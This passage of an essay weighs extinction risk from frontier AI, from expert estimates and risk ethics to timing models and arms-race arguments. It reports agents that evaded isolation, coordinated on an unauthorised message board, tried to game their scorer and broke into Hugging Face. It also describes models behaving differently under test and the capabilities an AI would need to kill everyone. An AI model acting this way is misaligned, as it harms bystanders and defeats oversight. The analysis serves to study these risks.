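The other route is loss of control, in which a system pursues something its developers did not want and they can't stop it. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* explains how this could happen without anybody intending it. Engineers design how an advanced model learns rather than how it behaves, and what it has learned is very hard to inspect. They then give it a goal and some rules. If a capable system can't easily reach the goal within the rules, it will tend to find a reading of them that permits what they were supposed to forbid, as corporate lawyers might. Staying switched on and gaining influence help with many goals, so a system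 could begin to seek both even if its assigned goal was harmless.

Such a system might also become much more capable quickly. Bengio (2024) argued that if an AI were as good as the best AI researchers, hundreds of thousands of copies could work on its successor, and AI might far exceed human ability within months. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, identifies it as what the people building AI actually fear.

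Irving thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and coordinating with other AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own (*Media Monitor*, 2026). He says companies deliberately train for very similar abilities. But a system with all four skills would still need a reason to use them against us, and Irving counts its motives and people's responses as separate influences on the odds. The system would also need a way to manage without human workers. Bengio suggests robots, which he expected AI to help improve.

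### What the estimates measure

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems follow human intentions, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He considers the risk from existing models low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026). His estimate concerned a future superintelligence, and he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling one and was not clearly on track to find such a plan.

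Irving's figure of about 50%, which he published in Time in October 2026, is less specific about timing. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, but he doesn't say by when we would be dead. He chose 50% because he thinks several basic questions about AI remain open, and he doesn't claim the figure is precise. Later that month Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told a summit that the ten-year risk was one in three and depended on what people did next, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*.

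These numbers are all estimates, not measured frequencies. When Feynman estimated the risk from the shuttle's boosters, he could start from the record of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief. It may be well informed, but we have no record to check it against.

Insiders know the systems best. They have also chosen to work on this problem, most of their colleagues take it seriously, and their employers benefit when people think the technology is powerful. Thompson complains that most people who publish such warnings then go back to work and announce that progress is accelerating, often in a tone close to bragging. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation prompted Hubinger's remark, denies that the fear is a marketing stunt and says executives sound more frightened in private.

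Surveying many researchers reduces the influence of a few worried people. One of the largest surveys, conducted in 2023, asked researchers across the field for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of the 2,778 participants answered that question, with a median answer of 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Another version of the question, limited to the next hundred years, had a mean of 14.4%.

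These answers don't measure quite the same thing as Hubinger's. The question covers a future in which humans survive but have permanently lost control of their affairs, and its main version sets no deadline. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions presupposed an existential threat. It also reports that the organisers invited about 20,000 people. Only about one in seven took part, and if many others refused for Dietterich's reason, the results are too high. But the survey is three years old, and AI has become far more capable since.

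Who answers can greatly affect the result. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction, the organisers asked the audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, though the wording of the question also differed slightly.

Repetition can also make a number look better supported than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 AI models' answers to the same sort of question. The paper warns that the models are probably echoing their training data, which includes the expert polls. Their agreement with the experts therefore adds little independent evidence.

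Individual estimates differ far more than the averages suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, as putting the chance of "doom" from AI at under 0.01%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the danger, at over 95%. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because "doom" can mean extinction or only a permanent loss of power. But a ratio of nearly 10,000 to 1 is too large for definitions alone to explain, and these people also disagree about how advanced AI would behave.

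### If the sceptics are right

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and teaches at Stanford, calls the extinction fear "complete and absolute nonsense". He told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the public debate had become a clown show. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, though he does not extend this comparison to AI agents. He wants governments to concentrate on near-term risks, including cybersecurity and product liability.

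Kaplan describes a fear that machines will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up. Bengio's account doesn't require this, because a system can find loopholes in its instructions without being conscious or resentful, and he says that consciousness may not matter to the danger. Until recently, the mathematician Timothy Gowers relied on a similar objection, that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now thinks that this kind of argument has well-known answers that a sceptic must address. He says he doesn't know how worried to be.

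Franzen gives two other reasons for doubt. He expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and he thinks people could call on equally powerful AIs to defend them. Bengio doubts the first, because he sees no reason for future systems to share human instincts, and because bargains between two sides hold only while neither is confident of defeating the other. Franzen's second reason is stronger, but it assumes that somebody has built equally powerful AIs that really are on our side, and Hubinger says nobody yet knows how to do that for superintelligence.

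Bengio's replies show that the danger is possible, but not that it is likely. A long chain of plausible steps can still have a low probability, so a reader could accept all his points and still end up much closer to LeCun's view than to Irving's.

If Kaplan and LeCun are right, the exploration analogy becomes much stronger, because the harm would be survivable and probably bounded, though it could still be very large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the death toll. With practical safeguards in place, five risks still exceeded 10%, including the concentration of power, and weapons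 and cyberattacks.

A disaster that killed a million people would count as bounded, because most people and institutions would survive. But it would fall on bystanders, who had no more part in developing frontier AI than the Taíno had in Columbus's voyages. Even if the sceptics are right that the worst outcome won't happen, bystanders would still be exposed to serious harm without their consent.

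### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could exploit flaws in software, and had meant to keep each one isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains what went wrong. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices.

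About 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. Some hoped that data at Hugging Face would show how the scoring worked. They believed the scorer would check whether they had solved the task as intended, but OpenAI had never built in that check.

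The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. They joined in because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their fellow agents. No human had told them to attack anyone. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues still described the possibility that AI systems might evade human control and cause large-scale harm by themselves as a "more speculative concern". These agents evaded control, though the harm they caused was not large-scale.

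Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither had a cloud provider's customer whose computing space the agents also used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether customers' data had been affected. It had closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says that OpenAI came forward five days later and Hugging Face's chief executive believed there had been no malicious intent.

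The harm reached bystanders, who contained it. That counts in the defenders' favour, since people noticed the failure, stopped it and learned from it, as NASA did after the Apollo 1 fire. It also gives Franzen's second argument some support, because Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it had to switch to a model it could run itself. But Franzen's argument also depends on AIs helping us against other AIs, and hundreds of these agents sided with each other against their instructions.

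The containment was partly a matter of luck. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, but activity had already dropped sharply the day before, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at once for reasons METR doesn't know. The agents were also trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they wanted to do Hugging Face lasting damage. METR's brief did not cover the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after the period METR studied.

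Apollo's quarantine is a close comparison. The Lunar Receiving Laboratory leaked repeatedly, but nobody outside was harmed because the Moon dust was sterile. The leaks were good evidence about the laboratory, but they didn't show what a dangerous organism would have done. Similarly, the break-in shows that one leading company could not isolate its agents in the summer of 2026, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could contain a much more capable system that was trying to spread. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the break-in a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get, though the claim that it may be the last is a guess.

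### Whether the public has agreed

Nobody has asked the world's people whether they accept the danger from frontier AI, and polls are a poor substitute for asking them. Franzen reports a survey of about 2,300 people by the American firm Blue Rose Research, dated 9 September 2026. In that survey, 64% considered it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would one day put human survival at risk, and 80% thought that widespread job losses would come within a decade.

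There are reasons for some caution about the poll. Blue Rose is aligned with the Democratic Party, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had criticised its earlier AI polling for leading questions. Blue Rose also published the figures the day after Coxon's resignation, and one commentator thought they showed a year's worth of change in a single week. A shift that fast may reverse. People can also think a danger is likely and still want to go ahead, as some of the Apollo astronauts did.

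An October 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of American adults came closer to measuring consent. It found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until proven safe and controllable, while only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence and so had an interest in this result, but the gap is large enough that better wording would probably not reverse it.

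Taken at face value, these polls suggest that most Americans have not agreed to the risk. Even if a poll found that most people accepted it, that would not amount to informed consent, which each person gives separately and is free to refuse. People who objected would still be exposed along with everyone else. The polls also cover only the United States, which has about 4% of the people exposed.

### Images that put everyone aboard

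Some people who worry about AI also compare it to a voyage, but they change who is aboard. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, borrows a rocket analogy from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute. In this analogy, AI needs power, steering and a destination, and its builders have put most of their effort into power. Tegmark points out that NASA worked through everything that might go wrong before it launched the Apollo astronauts. He uses the analogy to argue for safety work because he wants the voyage to succeed.

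In the New York Times in 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin compared AI to an aeroplane. They asked whether you would board if half the engineers who built it told you there was a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone aboard. They were drawing on a 2022 survey of AI researchers, an earlier round of the one Dietterich declined to answer. The analogy makes the researchers' estimates sound firmer than they are, because aircraft engineers have crash records and tests of parts, and the researchers had nothing comparable. Many of them also hadn't worked on the AI systems in question.

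The passenger analogy also gives the reader a choice that few people have. A nervous passenger can stay in the departure lounge, though in the case of AI, holding back might also lead to deaths. The analogy would be more accurate if the passengers woke up in their seats with the engines running, because nobody can decline to live in a world with superintelligent AI once a company has built it.

In a 2018 dialogue, Yudkowsky imagined engineers who planned to reach the Moon by pointing a rocket at its apparent position in the sky, without having worked out the mathematics of the flight. Pessimists have since extended the analogy by putting all of humanity aboard. They say a rocket without a flight plan will almost certainly miss, because the Moon fills so little of the sky, and they think an AI without carefully specified goals will miss in the same way. Critics reply that the target for AI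 is much bigger, because a small error in a rocket's course grows over 384,000 km, while an AI with slightly wrong values might still treat people decently. The rocket analogy can't settle this dispute, which is about how advanced AI works.

These images include the people who would suffer, which corrects the main fault of the ordinary exploration analogy. Their own fault is that they treat the danger as a single launch. AI companies have so far released one model after another and fixed what went wrong, which looks more like Apollo's series of test flights. Bengio doubts that this can continue, because he isn't sure we would get many attempts against a system that finds loopholes better than our best lawyers. If he is right, the releases so far have been safe partly because the models' abilities were limited.

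### A 1% chance of killing everyone

If a project has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive and otherwise harms no one, the expected number of deaths is 82 million. Gowers points out that, by the same arithmetic, reducing the probability by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

American law allows 0.0001 expected casualties among the public for one rocket launch. The imaginary project exceeds that limit by a factor of 820 billion. It also gives each person a 1 in 100 chance of death, which is 10,000 times the individual limit of 1 in a million.

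| Chance of killing everyone | Whose figure | Expected deaths | Multiple of the launch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hubinger's minimum for the next decade | 820 million | 8.2 trillion |
| 1% | The example | 82 million | 820 billion |
| 0.01% | LeCun's upper limit | 820,000 | 8.2 billion |
| 1 in a billion | Mueller's lower odds for deadly Moon germs | 8.2 | 82,000 |
| 1 in 82 trillion | The launch rule, applied literally | 0.0001 | 1 |

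The third row should trouble sceptics a little. Someone who thinks the fear absurd and puts the risk just below LeCun's limit would still be accepting hundreds of thousands of expected deaths, though LeCun's figure may include outcomes short of extinction, which would lower the total. To avoid this conclusion, a sceptic would have to put the probability far lower, which takes more confidence than most people can justify about a technology that doesn't yet exist.

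But the last two rows show two problems with copying the launch rule. The rule would have forbidden Apollo, even on NASA's own optimistic figures. And no one could ever show that a new technology had less than a 1 in 82 trillion chance of killing everyone, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be far larger than that.

There are other reasons regulators can't simply apply the launch limit to AI. A launch is a single event, while an AI company makes a series of decisions about training and release, so a limit would have to apply to one of those decisions or to a year of activity. A regulator can trace an injury to a piece of debris more easily than a cyberattack to one of several models. The launch limit also reflects what people think launches are worth, and advanced AI might be worth far more or far less. Regulators elsewhere don't agree on a number that could be used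 for AI either. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people varied between industries and countries by a factor of 100,000.

Extinction also differs in kind from a very large accident, because nobody would be left to recover and no later generations would exist. The expected number of deaths does not include that loss, so if it is wrong as a measure of how bad extinction would be, it is probably too low.

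### Limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies should nevertheless decide in advance how much risk is too much. They define a risk threshold in terms of probability and severity. For example, a system must not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Companies were mostly using capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do a specific thing, such as give real help with a biological weapon. Governments were also using compute thresholds, based on the amount of computation used in training.

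They would use each of these for a different purpose. The amount of computing is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so they would use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capabilities are a better guide, and companies can test for them. People care about how likely they are to get hurt, and only a risk threshold addresses that directly, but nobody can yet estimate that likelihood reliably. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. A company would choose its risk limit, work out how a model could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the company added safeguards.

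The best reason to set a risk limit in advance is that a company that has spent a fortune on a model has every incentive to decide afterwards that the risk is acceptable. But with a fixed limit, the company may be tempted to underestimate the risk instead, as Koessler and colleagues admit. They suggest using outside assessors, or dividing a risk into steps and having different people estimate each one, so that no one can easily steer the total. Such safeguards matter because people with a stake in the result can badly underestimate a risk, as the shuttle managers did when they put theirs at 1 in 100,000.

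For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, it makes sense to count only the risk a new model adds. But if each company treats its rivals' next models as part of the background risk, each can argue that its own model adds almost nothing, and all of them can behave recklessly on that basis. Koessler and colleagues want regulators to explore the subject because they think a government has a better claim than a company to decide what risk the public should bear.

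Practice has moved only part of the way towards the proposal. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must define tiers of risk by capability and explain which tiers they consider acceptable. They may also add estimates of risk. In the United States, Anthropic judged in its safety report of August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from AI that does research and development by itself was low, though Maxwell notes that the company was less confident of this than before. A launch company could not get a licence by describing its risk as "low", because regulators could not compare that description with the limit of 0.0001.

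## When may people be exposed to a danger they did not choose?

Defenders of rapid AI development can accept that it endangers people who never agreed to it and still deny that this makes it wrong. American law lets rocket companies expose people under the flight path to a small risk without asking them, and most people think that is fine.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of killing people must be before imposing it no longer violates their rights. If any chance violates them, nobody may drive a car through a town where other people live. If only chances above some limit do, that limit needs a justification. Traditional theories of rights can't easily supply one, because they forbid stealing a penny as firmly as stealing a fortune and so treat no amount as too small to count.

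### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues that everyone has a right not to be put in danger by other people's actions, but that society couldn't function if this right had no exceptions. He doesn't think the exceptions can depend on actual consent, because each resident of a town could then veto everyone else's driving and heating.

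The simplest rule Hansson considers allows a risk whenever the total benefits outweigh it. Standard risk analysis follows this rule, which would let a factory endanger its neighbours if customers elsewhere gain more than the neighbours lose. Hansson thinks this treats the neighbours only as numbers to be added up. But requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, since a stranger's drive across Stockholm does nothing for the pedestrians he passes.

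Hansson's solution is to let people exchange risks. Drivers endanger one another, and each gains from being allowed to drive. People can also exchange different risks. Someone may live beside a factory whose products she never buys, and buy the products of another factory that endangers somebody else. Across a whole society, such exchanges can leave everyone better off. But they could also leave one class doing all the dangerous work for very little while another takes most of the benefit. Hansson's final rule therefore allows people to expose someone to a risk only if the whole system of risk-taking is fair and leaves her better off.

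He calls this a preliminary proposal, and it leaves many questions open, including how to measure an advantage. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) still presents the idea as only part of a solution. It adds that the system may have to remove or compensate for inequalities that disease and disability cause.

Many of AI's smaller dangers could meet these conditions. A government could make AI companies insure against the cyberattacks their models enable, and tax the companies to support people who lose their jobs. Someone who never used AI might still gain more than they lose, through cheaper goods and better medicine. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, and the rest goes to society. This supports the claim that bystanders gain, but it is an average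 over past inventions, so it doesn't show who gets the other 98% and is no guide to an invention that might kill its users.

The danger of extinction is much harder to fit into Hansson's scheme. After a crash, traffic continues and an insurer can pay the injured, but nobody could compensate anyone after an extinction. The exchange of risks is also unequal, because a farmer in Peru gets no matching permission to endanger an AI laboratory in San Francisco.

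It counts in the defenders' favour that extinction risk from AI falls on everybody more or less equally. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still do it, to avoid an injustice to the repairman. Extinction risk from AI doesn't single out one person like this, so any unfairness has to come from who gains from the risk and who decides to take it.

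*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make the decisions, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. For frontier AI, the result is roughly as follows.

| Group | Exposed to the worst outcome | Likely gain if AI goes well | Influence on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and large shareholders | Yes | Very large | Most of it |
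| Laboratory staff | Yes | Large | Some |
| Voters in countries with leading laboratories | Yes | Uncertain, perhaps large | Indirect |
| People in other countries | Yes | More uncertain | Almost none |
| People not yet born | They might never exist | Possibly enormous | None |

The founders are at least risking their own lives too, unlike the merchants who financed Magellan. But most people are in the lower rows, where they share the danger and have little or no say. Hansson's account could still permit the risk if it really worked to these people's advantage and they got a fair share of the gains. Some defenders argue that it does work to their advantage, even if the danger is very high.

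### The cost of waiting

Andreessen makes the claim most bluntly. He writes in his manifesto that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths a suppressed AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". He mentions car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, but he doesn't estimate how many people a slowdown would kill or weigh those deaths against any risk from AI itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the present worry about AI, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom, 2026). The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will eventually kill them. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless chance of death. About 170,000 people die every day,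 and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If ageing stopped and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

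Bostrom's 97% figure means that a launch would raise average life expectancy, not that it would be acceptable. He notes that the risk in his formula could also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years each would still raise the average. Hansson's complaint about ordinary risk analysis also applies here, because the formula doesn't account for whether the people who die are the people who gain.

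Few people who want to slow AI want to stop it forever, so the more useful question is how long to wait. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, about 0.7% of the people now alive would die because of a year's delay. By this rough calculation, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

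The break-even point is somewhat lower when the risk is high, because people who die during the delay lose only a chance of being saved. An earlier launch might have killed them too.

| Chance of extinction if launched now | Level it must fall below after a year's delay | Share of the risk that the delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.6% | Under 1% |
| 10% | 9.3% | About 7% |
| 1% | 0.27% | About 73% |
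| 0.01% | No reduction is enough | More than all of it |

Someone who shares Irving's view of the risk should accept a year's delay for almost any improvement in safety, while someone who shares LeCun's should reject the delay no matter how much safer it would make AI. So people who disagree about a pause may have the same values and differ only on how dangerous AI is, or on how much safer researchers could make it in a year.

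Bostrom's own timing model is more impatient than this. It gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, 1 in 40 or 2.5%, which produces an average of 40 years left. But most people die old, so the share who will die next year is only 0.7%. The difference matters a lot for short delays. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 10% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's formula then recommends launching immediately. With the actual death rate in place of his, the same formula recommends waiting about five years. (The low rate would be wrong for a delay of several decades, because the people now alive would be getting older.)

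His more elaborate models let the pace of safety work vary. He expects researchers to learn most just after they have a system capable of superintelligence and before they release it widely, because they can then study the system itself. In many of these models, the best strategy is to move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version, developers test the system repeatedly and release it when the results are good enough.

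The plan depends on developers being able to pause at that point and on the tests showing how a system behaves outside them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A system that behaved well only when tested could pass every time. Bostrom also says that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

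### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission is future generations, which Bostrom deliberately leaves for later work. He counts only people alive now, although more people will be born during a year's delay than will die. If humanity might last for thousands of centuries, extinction would prevent a vast number of lives, so a much smaller cut in the risk would justify waiting. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that very long delays could be right on that view. Not everyone thinks that failing to create people is a loss, but anyone who gives that loss even modest weight should be more willing to wait than the 0.7-point figure suggests.

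The calculation also leaves out quality of life. If superintelligence would make people healthier and richer as well as longer-lived, they lose more by waiting. Bostrom includes this in his later models and finds that it favours an earlier launch, but the effect is limited. Once life after superintelligence is good enough, the main thing is to live to see it, so making that life a thousand times better hardly changes the best launch date.

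Other assumptions favour speed. One is that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, although new treatments need trials and factories. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths in its first year, the break-even point would drop to about 0.07 percentage points. Bostrom himself points out that a slowdown could exempt narrower AI systems designed for medicine, and that if those began to extend people's lives, everyone could wait longer for superintelligence. But he also notes that waiting leaves people exposed to war, engineered diseases and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might reduce.

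A more basic problem with comparing expected deaths is that a gamble on extinction happens only once, so the results cannot average out over many cases. A cautious person could therefore insist on a better bargain than the break-even figure without making a mistake in arithmetic. Hansson accepts the method for road safety. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, there are enough accidents that about 100 fewer people really will die each year.

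Critics of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* mostly object to how people will use it. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter predicted that readers would remember the surgery and the slogan and forget the assumptions. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's point of view all things considered, but thought it worth examining one element at a time. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. On Bostrom's model, someone Häggström's age should be more willing to launch early than a student who sees the same risk.

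That difference between ages weakens the surgery analogy. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. A surgeon can operate on one patient and let another refuse, but a company that launches superintelligence exposes everybody to the risk, including those who said no. A hospital can't operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would improve that patient's odds.

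Defenders of AI development have a good reply, which is that no option has everyone's consent. People with cancer never agreed to wait for a cure. If governments slow AI and a cure comes five years late, some of those people will die because of a decision in which they had as little say as the Peruvian farmer.

Most people nevertheless see a difference between endangering people and failing to rescue them. Regulators make companies test new drugs before selling them, and some patients die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. Hardly anyone calls this murder, though Andreessen's principle would seem to require it. But people wouldn't accept a trial that lasted a century either. The deaths during a delay count against it, and anyone who proposes a pause should be able to explain what researchers will learn in that time.

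### If a rival would do it anyway

Governments and companies often defend fast development by pointing to rivals. If someone else will create the danger anyway, holding back seems to protect nobody and give the prize to a rival. Spain backed Columbus partly because it feared he would take his plan elsewhere, and NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon when it did partly because the Soviet Union might get there first.

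Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would be dangerous in three ways. First, the United States might lose. Second, the race might start a war, because each side would have trouble judging the other's strength and might fear that a sudden advance would make its nuclear weapons useless. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status is already disputed, would become even more likely. Third, both countries might lose control of the AI, and then it wouldn't matter which had been ahead.

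The race to develop frontier AI differs from earlier races because the winner could lose control of what it builds. Spain would have lost an empire if Portugal had reached the Americas first, and the United States would have lost prestige if the Soviet Union had reached the Moon first. But a country gains nothing by being the first to build a system it can't control. Racing also makes that outcome more likely, because it leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and rewards whoever is least careful.

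They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as finding that American companies and officials created almost all of the story of a race. The United States doesn't always act as if it believes that story, since it has allowed conditional sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because a government that was racing might hide it. They also worry that talking about a race could start one.

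The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best argument for racing to build superintelligence in June 2024. He wrote that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could spend part of that lead on making superintelligence safe, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumed China would let this happen without attacking, and that the US government would spend its lead on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so, and an American monopoly on superintelligence might also tempt a dictator in the United States.

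Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rival developing superintelligence alone would be fairly careful and run a 5% risk of extinction, while a race would raise the risk to 15% and give each side an even chance of winning if humanity survived. Racing would then cut the rival's chance of winning from 95% to 42.5%, but add ten percentage points to the risk of extinction. That is worthwhile only if living under the rival would be at least about a fifth as bad as everyone dying. Some people would say it would be that bad, and during the Cold War a few said "Better dead than Red". If both sides could agree to be careful, neither would have to choose between a rival's victory and a higher risk of extinction.

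An American or a Chinese citizen might accept that bargain to avoid foreign rule. But nearly four in five people live in neither country, and many of them would presumably care more about surviving than about who won. Each side can say that the other would have endangered these people anyway, but that is a poor justification when both sides use it.

The race reply is still right that the danger would remain if the United States stopped and other developers carried on. Rendall and colleagues therefore put most of their hope in safety research, which a country can benefit from sharing even with a rival. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so the same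 reasoning applies. Sharing safety methods would help only if researchers found some that worked, and a developer in a hurry might not use them.

### Whether governments can consent for the public

If requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, governments seem the obvious bodies to decide. Elected representatives need only a majority to accept risks for their citizens, as they do when they set speed limits or approve power stations.

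The rules for rocket launches show how representatives can consent to a danger on the public's behalf. The limits are public numbers, people can comment before the limits change, and the regulator can refuse a licence. A citizen who thinks 0.0001 expected casualties per launch is too many knows what to complain about and to whom. Representatives can't meaningfully consent to a danger if nobody will tell them roughly how large it is, or if they can't refuse it. They also have to decide before the danger becomes irreversible, and most of the people exposed should have a representative.

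Frontier AI falls short of most of these conditions. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of thousands. No government represents more than a fraction of the people exposed, and people in smaller countries have had no vote on what happens in California. Better information wouldn't fix this lack of representation.

The September 2026 argument over Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown came closest to a public decision. A voluntary slowdown might well make everyone safer, but company executives would still decide how much danger the public faces, and they could speed up again whenever they liked.

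Americans elected the administration that resisted this call, so one could say that it had accepted the risk for them. Officials may make hard choices that many voters dislike, and polls showing that most Americans want AI slowed or stopped don't settle the matter. But the administration's main reason was competition. Rendall and colleagues list it among the critics who say that regulation would make the United States lose ground to its competitors, and quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The public can't tell from a slogan how much danger the government has accepted for them, or what would change its mind. Trump also said that a smart president was all it would take to rein in AI, according to a New York Times headline they cite, but even a smart president would need accurate warnings and the legal power to act on them.

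The serious objections to slowing down are practical. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse another one when it mattered. Exempting national security would push AI into military projects with less public oversight. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, progress might be explosive afterward. A temporary pause might also become permanent, or require a surveillance system that outlasted the emergency. He attaches no probabilities to these failures, so the list shows that a pause needs careful design but not that it would do more harm than good.

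The benefits and risks of a pause depend largely on who carries it out. Bostrom prefers that a leading company use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when competitors catch up, though early in 2026 he thought any lead was only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but might become an entrenched bureaucracy. A worldwide ban would cover the most people and carry the greatest danger of becoming permanent or oppressive. He also considers a short-term agreement between American and Chinese projects to stop large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres were idle. Amodei's appeal resembles the company-led pause but involves several companies, and it would share the weakness that one firm could break it.

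Rendall and colleagues worry about international limits for a different reason. States would have to accept close monitoring, and as methods improve, developers may eventually be able to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware that nobody can monitor. If so, an agreement would do little more than delay superintelligence, though by the break-even calculation a delay of a year or two could still be very valuable.

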